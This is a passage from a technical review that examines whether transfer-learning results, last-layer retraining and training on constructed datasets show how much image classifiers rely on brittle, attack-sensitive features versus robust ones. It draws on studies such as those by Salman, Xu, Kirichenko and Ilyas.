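Shrinking the images reverses the ranking on every task except CIFAR-10, whose images were already small. The accuracy curves across budgets for all the datasets then look much like those for CIFAR. Salman and colleagues think this supports their explanation but does not prove it, since resolution is only a crude measure of how fine the distinctions between classes are.

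Both halves of the table use the same source networks, so which network transfers better depends on the pictures in the new task as well as on the networks' features, contrary to premise 2. An enlarged small picture resembles a blurred or pixelated photograph, and Rusak and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated pictures. Much of the advantage on CIFAR may come from the same tolerance for missing detail. If so, good transfer to CIFAR and good accuracy under pixelation are not independent evidence.

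The results on the original pictures also weaken premise 1. Adversarial training with a budget of 3 appears to remove features that help distinguish flowers, pets and birds in datasets other than ImageNet. Those features may be brittle, but they are not specific to the source data. The training could also have damaged other features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from brittle ones.

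Resolution affects the results of Utrera and colleagues too, because all six of their target datasets consist of small pictures that they enlarged. They also tested photographs from Caltech-101, but only after shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels or filtering out the finest detail. The adversarially trained network did better on the shrunken photographs, 83.7% to 79.1%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, trained networks on ImageNet photographs they had blurred, or shrunk and enlarged again. Transfer to CIFAR-10 improved relative to ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy under adversarial attack fell. Matching image resolution between the two tasks can therefore help transfer without making a network harder to attack.

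### Regularisation

Xu and colleagues propose a more general competing explanation. They argue that adversarial training improves transfer because it is a form of regularisation, which is any restriction that narrows the range of functions a network can learn, such as a penalty on large weights. They also argue that robustness to attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer.

Their theoretical example uses the fact that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is 0 in every image of both the source and the target task. One network outputs $a$, and another outputs $a + 1000b$. The two networks give identical outputs on all real images, so they transfer equally well. An attacker who changes $b$ by 0.01 changes the second network's output by 10 and leaves the first network's output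 unchanged.

The example shows that transfer and attack accuracy can be unrelated. It is a weaker objection to the argument from transfer, because that argument is about reliance. The second network, like classifier B in the earlier example, is very sensitive to an input it does not rely on. Equal transfer correctly indicates equal reliance here, although an attack would make the networks look different.

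To analyse real transfer, Xu and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor $f$, which produces the outputs of the penultimate layer, and a last layer $g$. They define the relative transfer loss as the loss on the target task with the best new last layer, minus the loss on the source task:

$$\tau = \inf_{g} L_T(g \circ f) - L_S(g_S \circ f)$$

Here $g_S$ is the last layer trained on the source task. If $F$ is the set of feature extractors that the training method can produce, they prove that

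$$\tau \le \sup_{f \in F} \Big| \inf_{g} L_S(g \circ f) - \inf_{g} L_T(g \circ f) \Big|$$

The right-hand side is the largest gap between the two tasks that any extractor in $F$ could produce. Stronger regularisation makes $F$ smaller, which can lower this upper bound on the relative loss but cannot raise it. The loss itself may still rise while staying below the bound, although Xu and colleagues prove that it equals the bound for some target tasks.

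A network can have a low relative loss and still transfer poorly. A network with a source loss of 0.5 and a target loss of 0.9 has a relative loss of 0.4. One with losses of 1.2 and 1.4 has a relative loss of 0.2, although it is worse on both tasks. Too much regularisation can produce a network like the second.

Xu and colleagues tested the theory with fixed features, transferring networks from CIFAR-10 to house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They scored each network by its target accuracy minus its source accuracy, compared with the same difference for a standard network. Several interventions improved this score while making the network easier to attack:

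- They forced the weights of the last layer to be large, which pushes the extractor's outputs to be small. Across the settings, relative transfer and attack accuracy had a correlation of about −0.9.
- They strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the extractor.
- They penalised the extractor's Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each feature changes when the pixel values change.

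Adding random noise to the training images also improved relative transfer. Attack accuracy rose with a small amount of noise but fell with a large amount. Rotating or shifting the images, which is not regularisation under their theory, had no clear effect.

Doing worse on the source task raises a network's score. If source accuracy falls by ten points and target accuracy by four, the score rises by six. Xu and colleagues therefore report plain target accuracy as well. Most of the interventions improved target accuracy over standard training at some strength, and some beat adversarial training. A strong Jacobian penalty lowered it.

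These results refute the claim that a network must become harder to attack to transfer better, but they are weaker evidence about brittle features. A feature with a small Jacobian changes little when the pixels change, so a Jacobian penalty directly discourages brittle features. Xu and colleagues show that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to such a penalty when the changes are small enough. They attribute the lower attack accuracy under strong penalties to lower accuracy on the source task, and lower source accuracy need not mean that the network relies more on brittle features. Regularising with a Jacobian penalty and losing brittle features may therefore be the same process. That is less plausible for weight decay, which limits the weights regardless of whether a feature is brittle.

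As controls, Utrera and colleagues trained one network on images with random noise and another against a single-step attack. The single-step network transferred almost as well as one trained against a 20-step attack. The noise-trained network also transferred better than the standard one, but by a smaller margin. Part of the benefit therefore does not require attacks, while the rest depends on image changes chosen to mislead the network.

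### Larger pretrained models

Salman and colleagues say their results are consistent with the idea that adversarial training produces better features, but that "future work is needed to confirm or refute such hypotheses". In one version of this idea, the features resemble those people use. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted in 2020 that much research already relied on this version, although nobody had confirmed it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses modern adversarially trained classifiers to argue against a general link between adversarial training and human-like features. One of these classifiers is 78.8% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 63.9% for a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained with the same per-pixel budget of 4/255. Low source accuracy therefore handicaps such networks less than it did in 2020.

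Work with larger pretrained models supports the early result on some tasks and contradicts it on others. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO networks adversarially on ImageNet and used their features to judge how similar two images look. On unattacked images, the fine-tuned CLIP networks agreed with people more often than the originals, by 3% to 7%, and the DINO networks also improved. These gains are in judging similarity, which is a different task from classifying birds or cars.

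*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) used one CLIP network as a teacher for another. Adversarially fine-tuning the teacher on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, raised the student's accuracy on that dataset but drastically lowered it on several others, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Adversarial training on a narrow dataset can therefore make a broadly trained network less general, the opposite of what premise 1 suggests.

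A classifier can also be highly accurate on a familiar transfer task yet extremely sensitive to attack. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) compares several pretrained classifiers on CIFAR-10. The most accurate, a transformer, was also the most easily attacked, scoring 97.9% on ordinary images but close to zero under most attacks. Classifiers built on the features of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, scored only 71% to 82% on ordinary images but withstood attacks much better.

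Networks in common use are rarely adversarially trained. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, say that nearly all widely used pretrained models lack robustness to attack, and that developers often expect to add it during fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, note that high robustness on a new task requires adversarial fine-tuning even if the starting network is robust. A network's features before transfer are therefore an uncertain guide to the features the final classifier will rely on.

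Earlier researchers had argued that adversarial fine-tuning works only if the starting network is robust. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the results for a standard pretrained transformer depended heavily on the training schedule. When they fine-tuned it on aircraft pictures with a constant attack budget of 4/255, it reached only 7.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures. When they began without attacks and raised the budget gradually, the same starting network reached 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 32.0% under attack. The first result was therefore not evidence that the standard network lacked features on which a robust classifier could build.

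## Features a network has and features it uses

Transfer scores also don't establish which features the original classifier relied on. Fixed-feature transfer replaces a network's last layer, or head, so the score measures which features a new head can read out. Whether the original classifier relied on those features depends on the weights in the head that was replaced.

Suppose that the penultimate layer outputs only two numbers, $r$ and $b$. Each equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A small change to the image can move $r$ by at most 0.1 but can move $b$ by 1.5, so $r$ is robust and $b$ is brittle. The head computes

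$$s = w_r r + w_b b$$

and answers with the sign of $s$. One network has the weights (1, 0) and uses only the robust feature. Another has the same penultimate layer but the weights (0, 1), so it uses only the brittle feature. For a new task with the label $t$, the transfer score is

$$T = \max_{v_r,\,v_b} \; P\big(\mathrm{sign}(v_r r + v_b b) = t\big)$$

The original weights $w_r$ and $w_b$ do not appear in this formula, so the two networks must have the same score. If $r$ and $b$ predict $t$ as well as they predicted $y$, the best new head gives them equal weight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

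| Test | Original head using $r$ | Original head using $b$ | New head on either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| Robust feature shuffled | 50 | 97.7 | 74.9 |
| Brittle feature shuffled | 97.7 | 50 | 74.9 |
| Small attack | 96.4 | 15.9 | 71.4 |

The original heads rely on opposite features, and a small attack exposes the difference, but both networks transfer with 99.8% accuracy.

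In a real network, training adjusts the head and the earlier layers together. The loss affects a feature only through its weight in the head, so it does not directly preserve a feature with zero weight. Only experiments can show whether real networks keep features that have little or no weight in the head.

### Birds and backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on spurious features have often learned the relevant features too. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs combined with separate landscape photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among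 the four combinations of bird and background.

ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained on several versions of the data, then tested on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
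| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network trained on no images of waterbirds on land misclassified most images in at least one mismatched group. It still recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a whole image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-feature example.

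They then froze a network trained on the standard data and replaced its head with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. They trained the new head ten times on different balanced subsets, with a penalty that discouraged the use of unhelpful features, and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network using group labels. Mean accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background is a helpful cue in 95% of the training images.

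The features for recognising birds might have come from ImageNet instead of Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from random weights on images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same class of object in training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A new head could still identify the clothing with high accuracy. It was less accurate when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than digits.

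Retraining the head may not remove every unwanted cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious feature is a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. According to the study, a better worst-group score may not mean that the unwanted features no longer influence predictions.

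Backgrounds are usually robust to small pixel changes, so these experiments concern spurious features more than brittle ones. The closest evidence on brittleness comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained a new head for a standard ResNet-50 on stylised photographs. This raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered its accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 36.7%. A head trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 30.6% and an ImageNet-C accuracy of 40.7%. Changing the head shifted the balance between shape and texture but did little to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Much of the damage from corruptions may occur in earlier layers, although a head trained on corrupted images might have recovered more accuracy.

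The distinction may also explain why Geirhos and colleagues' best network for object detection had no more shape bias than a standard one. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this network's features carried good information about shape, but that its last layer, which an object detector does not use, gave more weight to texture.

### How the training data shape the head

A new head can also make a network rely more on a spurious feature. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied networks that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in the training data, so gender is a spurious cue. One network was trained with GroupDRO, a method that reduces the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. *BiasFlow* then froze the network's features and trained a fresh head on the ordinary, unbalanced data, and worst-group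 accuracy fell to 40.7%. A standard network given the same kind of fresh head scored 40.0%.

The GroupDRO network is a real case similar to the two-feature example. Its two heads receive the same features but behave very differently. A separate linear classifier could also predict the recorded gender from those features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues stress that this does not show that the original head used gender. They also warn that the fall to 40.7% could partly reflect differences in how the two heads were trained.

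Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining the last layer helps. Retraining brought a large improvement when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the original training data, and none when the balance was the same. Their measurements did not support their initial suspicion that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, dominated by the largest group, and that new images are not subject to this effect.

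The balance of the data therefore strongly affects which of the available features a head relies on. In a transfer test, the new head learns from the target dataset, so the features it relies on depend partly on that dataset. Transferring the same ImageNet network to two different collections of bird photographs could produce one classifier that relies on the birds and another that relies on the backgrounds.

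### Features that the task did not need

A network can contain features that did not help with the task it was trained on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects with independently chosen shapes, textures and colours. They trained networks to classify one of these properties, froze the weights, and trained a linear classifier to read out the others. Training made the needed property easier to read out and the other two harder, but accuracy on those two stayed above chance.

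Some of this information was available without training. A linear classifier could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. On a second dataset, which showed large letters made of small ones, it could identify the large or the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Part of a transfer score may therefore come from image information that the network's design preserves without training. A useful control is to run the same transfer test on an untrained copy of the network.

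Hermann and Lampinen also gave a small network lists of binary digits containing two cues. The easy cue could be computed with a weighted sum, while the hard one required a non-linear combination of the inputs. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one when it matched 80% of the time. The easy cue could be read out of the network even when it was useless, but the hard one could be read out reliably only when the network was using it.

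Successful read-out is weak evidence of reliance for easy features and better evidence for hard ones. A failed read-out is more informative in both cases, because the original head is also a weighted sum and cannot use a feature that no weighted sum can detect. A high transfer score shows that useful features are present, but the original head may have put most of its weight on brittle ones.

### Losses that pull the classes apart

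Transfer scores can also change for reasons with no obvious connection to brittleness. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, using eight networks for each. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best fixed features for most new tasks.

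The researchers traced the difference to class separation, which compares how far apart images of one class lie in the penultimate layer with how far apart images lie in general:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Each $\bar{d}$ is an average cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of features. If two toucans are on average 0.2 apart and two arbitrary images are 0.4 apart, $R^2$ is 0.5. A value near 1 means all toucans have nearly the same features. Such features suit a classifier that only has to output "toucan", but they leave out differences between toucans that might be useful for another task.

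The table shows five of the nine losses. Accuracies are percentages, and a lower mCE is better.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | mCE | Car models, fixed features | Car models, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 74.3 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 72.5 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
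| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 74.6 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Across all nine losses, class separation and average fixed-feature accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Kornblith and colleagues then varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.63 to 0.77. Accuracy on car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%, a drop that a difference in ImageNet accuracy cannot explain.

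Pets was an exception, where slightly stronger separation helped a little, and 25 of that dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. The highly separated features also worked better for relearning the ImageNet classes from a few images. These features are specialised for the original classes, which is a different fault from brittleness.

Corruption robustness and transfer give conflicting evidence here. Every other loss gave slightly better corruption robustness than softmax, which suggests less reliance on brittle features, but most transfer scores were worse, which suggests more. None of these losses involves altering the images, so class separation is the simpler explanation for the transfer results. However, the study did not measure accuracy under adversarial attack, so reliance on brittle features may also have changed.

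### Training all the weights

Full-network transfer erased almost all of the difference on car models. The accuracy of the network trained with squared error rose from 15.3% with fixed features to 91.4% after further training. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss mainly affected the last few layers, which also change a great deal during transfer. Full-network transfer therefore adds evidence about earlier layers, whose useful features may never reach the original head, but the further training can also remove robustness.

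Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with two that were also trained for corruption robustness, one on adversarially chosen noise and one with DeepAugment and AugMix. With the weights frozen, noise lowered the standard network's object detection score by 36%, compared with 22% and 16% for the other two, so part of the robustness transferred to the new task.

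After full-network training, both robust networks kept some advantage in object detection and in labelling every pixel of a scene, though a transformer without robustness training did better than either. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 lost the smallest share of its accuracy, so the robust networks no longer had an advantage. Yamada and Otani did not report a frozen-weight test on CIFAR-10, so the change of dataset may also have contributed to this result. In another experiment, lower learning rates preserved more robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images.

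They also compared four adversarially trained networks. The one trained with the smallest perturbation budget, 0.1, lost the least accuracy on ImageNet-C. After full-network training for object detection and scene labelling, however, it lost the largest share of its score under corruption. Corruption robustness before transfer was therefore a poor predictor of robustness afterwards.

Accuracy under attack can rise and then fall within a single training run. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to fine-tune a transformer, already trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures, on five datasets. On Caltech-256, several methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a weak attack of 1/255 per pixel peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%.

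Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses general features and later adds brittle ones from the new dataset. The curve is consistent with this explanation, but it would also be consistent with the network becoming more sensitive to useless inputs. Their mathematical model does not show which explanation is correct. It implies that updating all the weights lets a classifier succeed with weaker features, but in the model this update only doubles every relevant weight, which cannot change any decision.

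Further training can also bring back reliance on a spurious feature. Deng and colleagues trained their GroupDRO network further with the ordinary loss, for 30 passes through the unbalanced celebrity photographs, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) is a smaller study that compares only the finished networks. It adapted three ImageNet networks to four datasets and attacked them with perturbation limits from 0.001 to 0.5. The ranking depended on the dataset. Under projected gradient descent, the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.2% for ResNet-50 and 14.4% for MobileNet-v2, but on handwritten digits it was 31.9% for ResNet-50 and 69.6% for MobileNet-v2. The study reports no measurements before transfer or with frozen weights, so it cannot establish whether any network lost robustness. The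 attacks also seem weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every digit into the same grey square, which would leave accuracy at about 10%.

### Choosing a pretrained network

A developer who wants a starting point for a new task will discard the original head anyway, so it matters little which features that head used. A transfer test measures what the developer needs to know. Salman and colleagues' comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks is useful to such a developer whether or not it reveals anything about brittle features.

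Even so, a developer cannot tell from an accuracy score what the new head will rely on. The new head in the two-feature example is 99.8% accurate, but its accuracy drops to 71.4% under a small attack. Deng and colleagues recommend also training a fresh head on biased data and measuring its accuracy for each group. They tried to improve networks' results on this test by adding a training penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. For the GroupDRO network, the fresh head's worst-group accuracy rose from 40.7% to 64.1%, and a linear classifier's accuracy at reading out gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%.

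The benefit did not always carry over to another task. When the researchers trained new heads to detect smiles, the penalty raised the GroupDRO network's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6%. It lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 68.0% for a network trained with a method that gives extra weight to images an earlier network misclassified. The penalty had also removed information related to gender. In the GroupDRO network, the accuracy of reading out whether a person wore lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while accuracy for narrow eyes barely changed. Removing a feature that is spurious for one task can therefore make a network a worse starting point for another.

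## Training on brittle features alone

A transfer score doesn't show how much brittle and robust features each contribute, because the new head may use both. Ilyas and colleagues separated the two by building training sets of images in which only certain features match the labels. They trained new networks on these sets in the usual way and tested the networks on ordinary photographs.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

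Two of the sets depend on the penultimate layer of a trained network, whose outputs for an image $x$ form the list $g(x)$. For the robust set, Ilyas and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. They then followed these steps:

1. Take a training image $x$ with its label, such as a ship.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever it shows. It might be a frog.
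3. Change the pixels of the frog picture in 1,000 small steps, so that the network's features for it come as close as possible to its features for the ship.
4. Store the resulting picture $x_r$ with the label "ship".

The third step solves

$$\min_{x_r} \; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

Features that the network doesn't use should keep the values they had in the frog picture. Since that picture was chosen at random, those values carry no information about the label. The researchers assume the third step doesn't change these features, because they can't check every one.

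The non-robust set is made the same way, but with a standard network. Its pictures still look like the random starting pictures, so one labeled "ship" can look like a frog to a person. The table gives the networks' accuracy, in percent, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Only the network in the second row was trained on attacked images.

| Training images | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
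|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust set | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Non-robust set | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. How easily an attacker can fool a network therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method. The results were the same for network designs other than the one that supplied the features, so the images do not simply encode that network's weights.

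A standard network probably uses some robust features too, so the non-robust set may not contain only brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues built two more sets to address this.

### Attacked images with the target's label

The other two sets consist of adversarial examples. For each training image, the researchers chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the image until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each image by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, that is about 0.009 per value, or a little over two intensity levels in an 8-bit image. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

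In the random-target set, the target is equally likely to be any class. In the fixed-target set, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer". The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary test images with their true labels.

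| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-target set | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7 | 64.4 |

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, the scores were 55% and 44%.

In the random-target set, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so a network can learn to predict the label only from the attacker's alteration. If the alteration exploited a flaw, like the large weight that classifier B gives to a meaningless input, the new network would learn to depend on that input too. That input is only noise in ordinary photographs, so the network would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The actual score of 63.3% means that ordinary photographs of the target class contain some of the same patterns that the attack added.

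Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy under attack for the robust and non-robust sets but not for these two. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports it for five random-target sets of medical images. The new networks correctly classified at most 0.04% of attacked images, so their features were as brittle as the construction implies.

The experiment shows that useful brittle features exist and that a network can learn them. It does not measure how much a standard network relies on them when robust features are also available.

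### Leakage of robust features

The random-target set has a weakness because an attack can also shift robust features slightly towards the target class, and a network might learn from those shifts. Goh (2019) measured this weakness in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with one feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, under an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats, whose value rises to 1.1, and half show dogs, whose value rises to −0.9, so the average is 0.1. The average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. A classifier could learn from this small difference that high values mean "cat", and would then label every real photograph correctly using a robust feature.

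Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, choosing features simple enough that their robustness can be calculated exactly. A new linear classifier trained on the random-target set with only these features was 23.5% accurate on ordinary test images. This is a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for this set on CIFAR-10. Robust features could therefore account for more than a third of the 63.3%, although guessing alone would give 10% accuracy.

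The fixed-target set removes this explanation. If cats always become "dogs" and dogs always become "cats", every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog and has a value of −0.9. A classifier that learns from the robust feature will label low values "cat" and be wrong on every real photograph, so robust features can only lower the score. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on this version, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh accepts that brittle features probably explain most of the 43.7%.

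### Attacks that carry no useful feature

The brittle and robust features of each image in the fixed-target set also indicate different classes. A network that learned the brittle features gives the true class of an ordinary photograph, while one that learned the robust features gives the next class in the list. Testing the network against both the true labels and the shifted labels shows which features it learned.

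Nakkiran used this test on the attacks described earlier, which fool one network but not other networks trained on the same task. The table compares these attacks with standard ones, and all its figures are percentages. Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ limit was 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, and the limit per pixel was 8/255.

| How the fixed-target set was made | True class | Next class |
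|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on a standard network | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on an adversarially trained network | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, standard $\ell_2$ attack | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, standard per-pixel attack | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring $\ell_2$ attack | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring per-pixel attack | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Networks trained on the non-transferring attacks learned almost nothing about the true classes. They learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, as a person would. How the attacker searches for an attack thus determines whether it carries a useful feature.

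Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2026. Standard attacks gave 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, close to the original results, while non-transferring attacks gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

Engstrom and colleagues think Nakkiran's result supports a link between attacks that transfer and attacks that contain useful features. Their own evidence comes from training five network designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

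They also say that networks trained on their fixed-target set learn the brittle features in preference to the robust ones. Nakkiran's table supports this for the standard $\ell_2$ attack but not for the per-pixel attack, where the figure was 40.4% for the robust features and 23.7% for the brittle ones. Even so, 23.7% is nearly ten times the figure for the non-transferring version. The evidence that useful brittle features exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that networks learn them in preference to robust ones.

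### Learning from wrong labels

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) questions whether the attacks matter. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled the training images with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

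In a second experiment, Wallace also changed the subject of the images. He used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91.0% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that training on the relabelled adversarial examples is a special case of distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another.

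Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own explanation. A half-trained network might call green pictures "frog". A new network that learns this rule from the mistakes will get some real frogs right, because green backgrounds help predict frogs. Imitating another network gives good accuracy on new photographs only if the features learned from it are useful. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples support the reply, since their labels also match the attacked network's answers, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

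Unlike random targets, Wallace's labels are related to what the pictures show, because they come from the network's output on unaltered pictures. Wallace shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial examples, but this would not work with the random-target set. Without the attack, that set would consist of photographs with random labels, and no network could learn the classes from it.

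### Four ways of learning

All these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether brittle features also help networks that learn without them. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust sets for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They then trained networks on these sets with supervised learning and three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image), masked-image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise).

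To measure what the networks had learned, Li and colleagues froze them and trained a linear classifier on their features, using the same constructed images with their labels. They tested it on ordinary images and divided the result by what the same method achieves when it trains on ordinary images:

$$\mathrm{RU}_T = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the constructed set with method } T}{\text{accuracy after training on the original set with method } T}$$

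A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost. These are the ratios for three of the methods on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. Starting from random noise, Li and colleagues also built brittle features from networks trained without labels. The next table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, after training on these features; guessing gives 10%.

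| Source of the brittle features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-image network | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion network | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Each method learned best from its own brittle features, though contrastive learning did almost as well as masked-image modelling on the features from the masked-image network. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design, but transferred well between supervised networks of different designs.

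Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one learning method, and that a feature is truly useful only if it helps under every method. They therefore score each feature by its lowest ratio.

### What a failure under another method shows

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label. That correlation is a property of the images and labels, so it doesn't change with the training method. Li and colleagues instead measure whether a training method picks up the feature. Because they take the lowest ratio across methods, adding another method can lower a feature's score but never raise it.

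A method can ignore a feature for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Contrastive learning commonly uses recoloured copies of each image, which teaches a network to disregard colour, although colour is a good way to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Masked-image modelling and diffusion provide little incentive to learn faint patterns, because predicting them barely reduces the squared error of the network's reconstruction. The alterations in the non-robust set have an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.5, so their squared values add up to at most 0.25, or an average of about 0.00008 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

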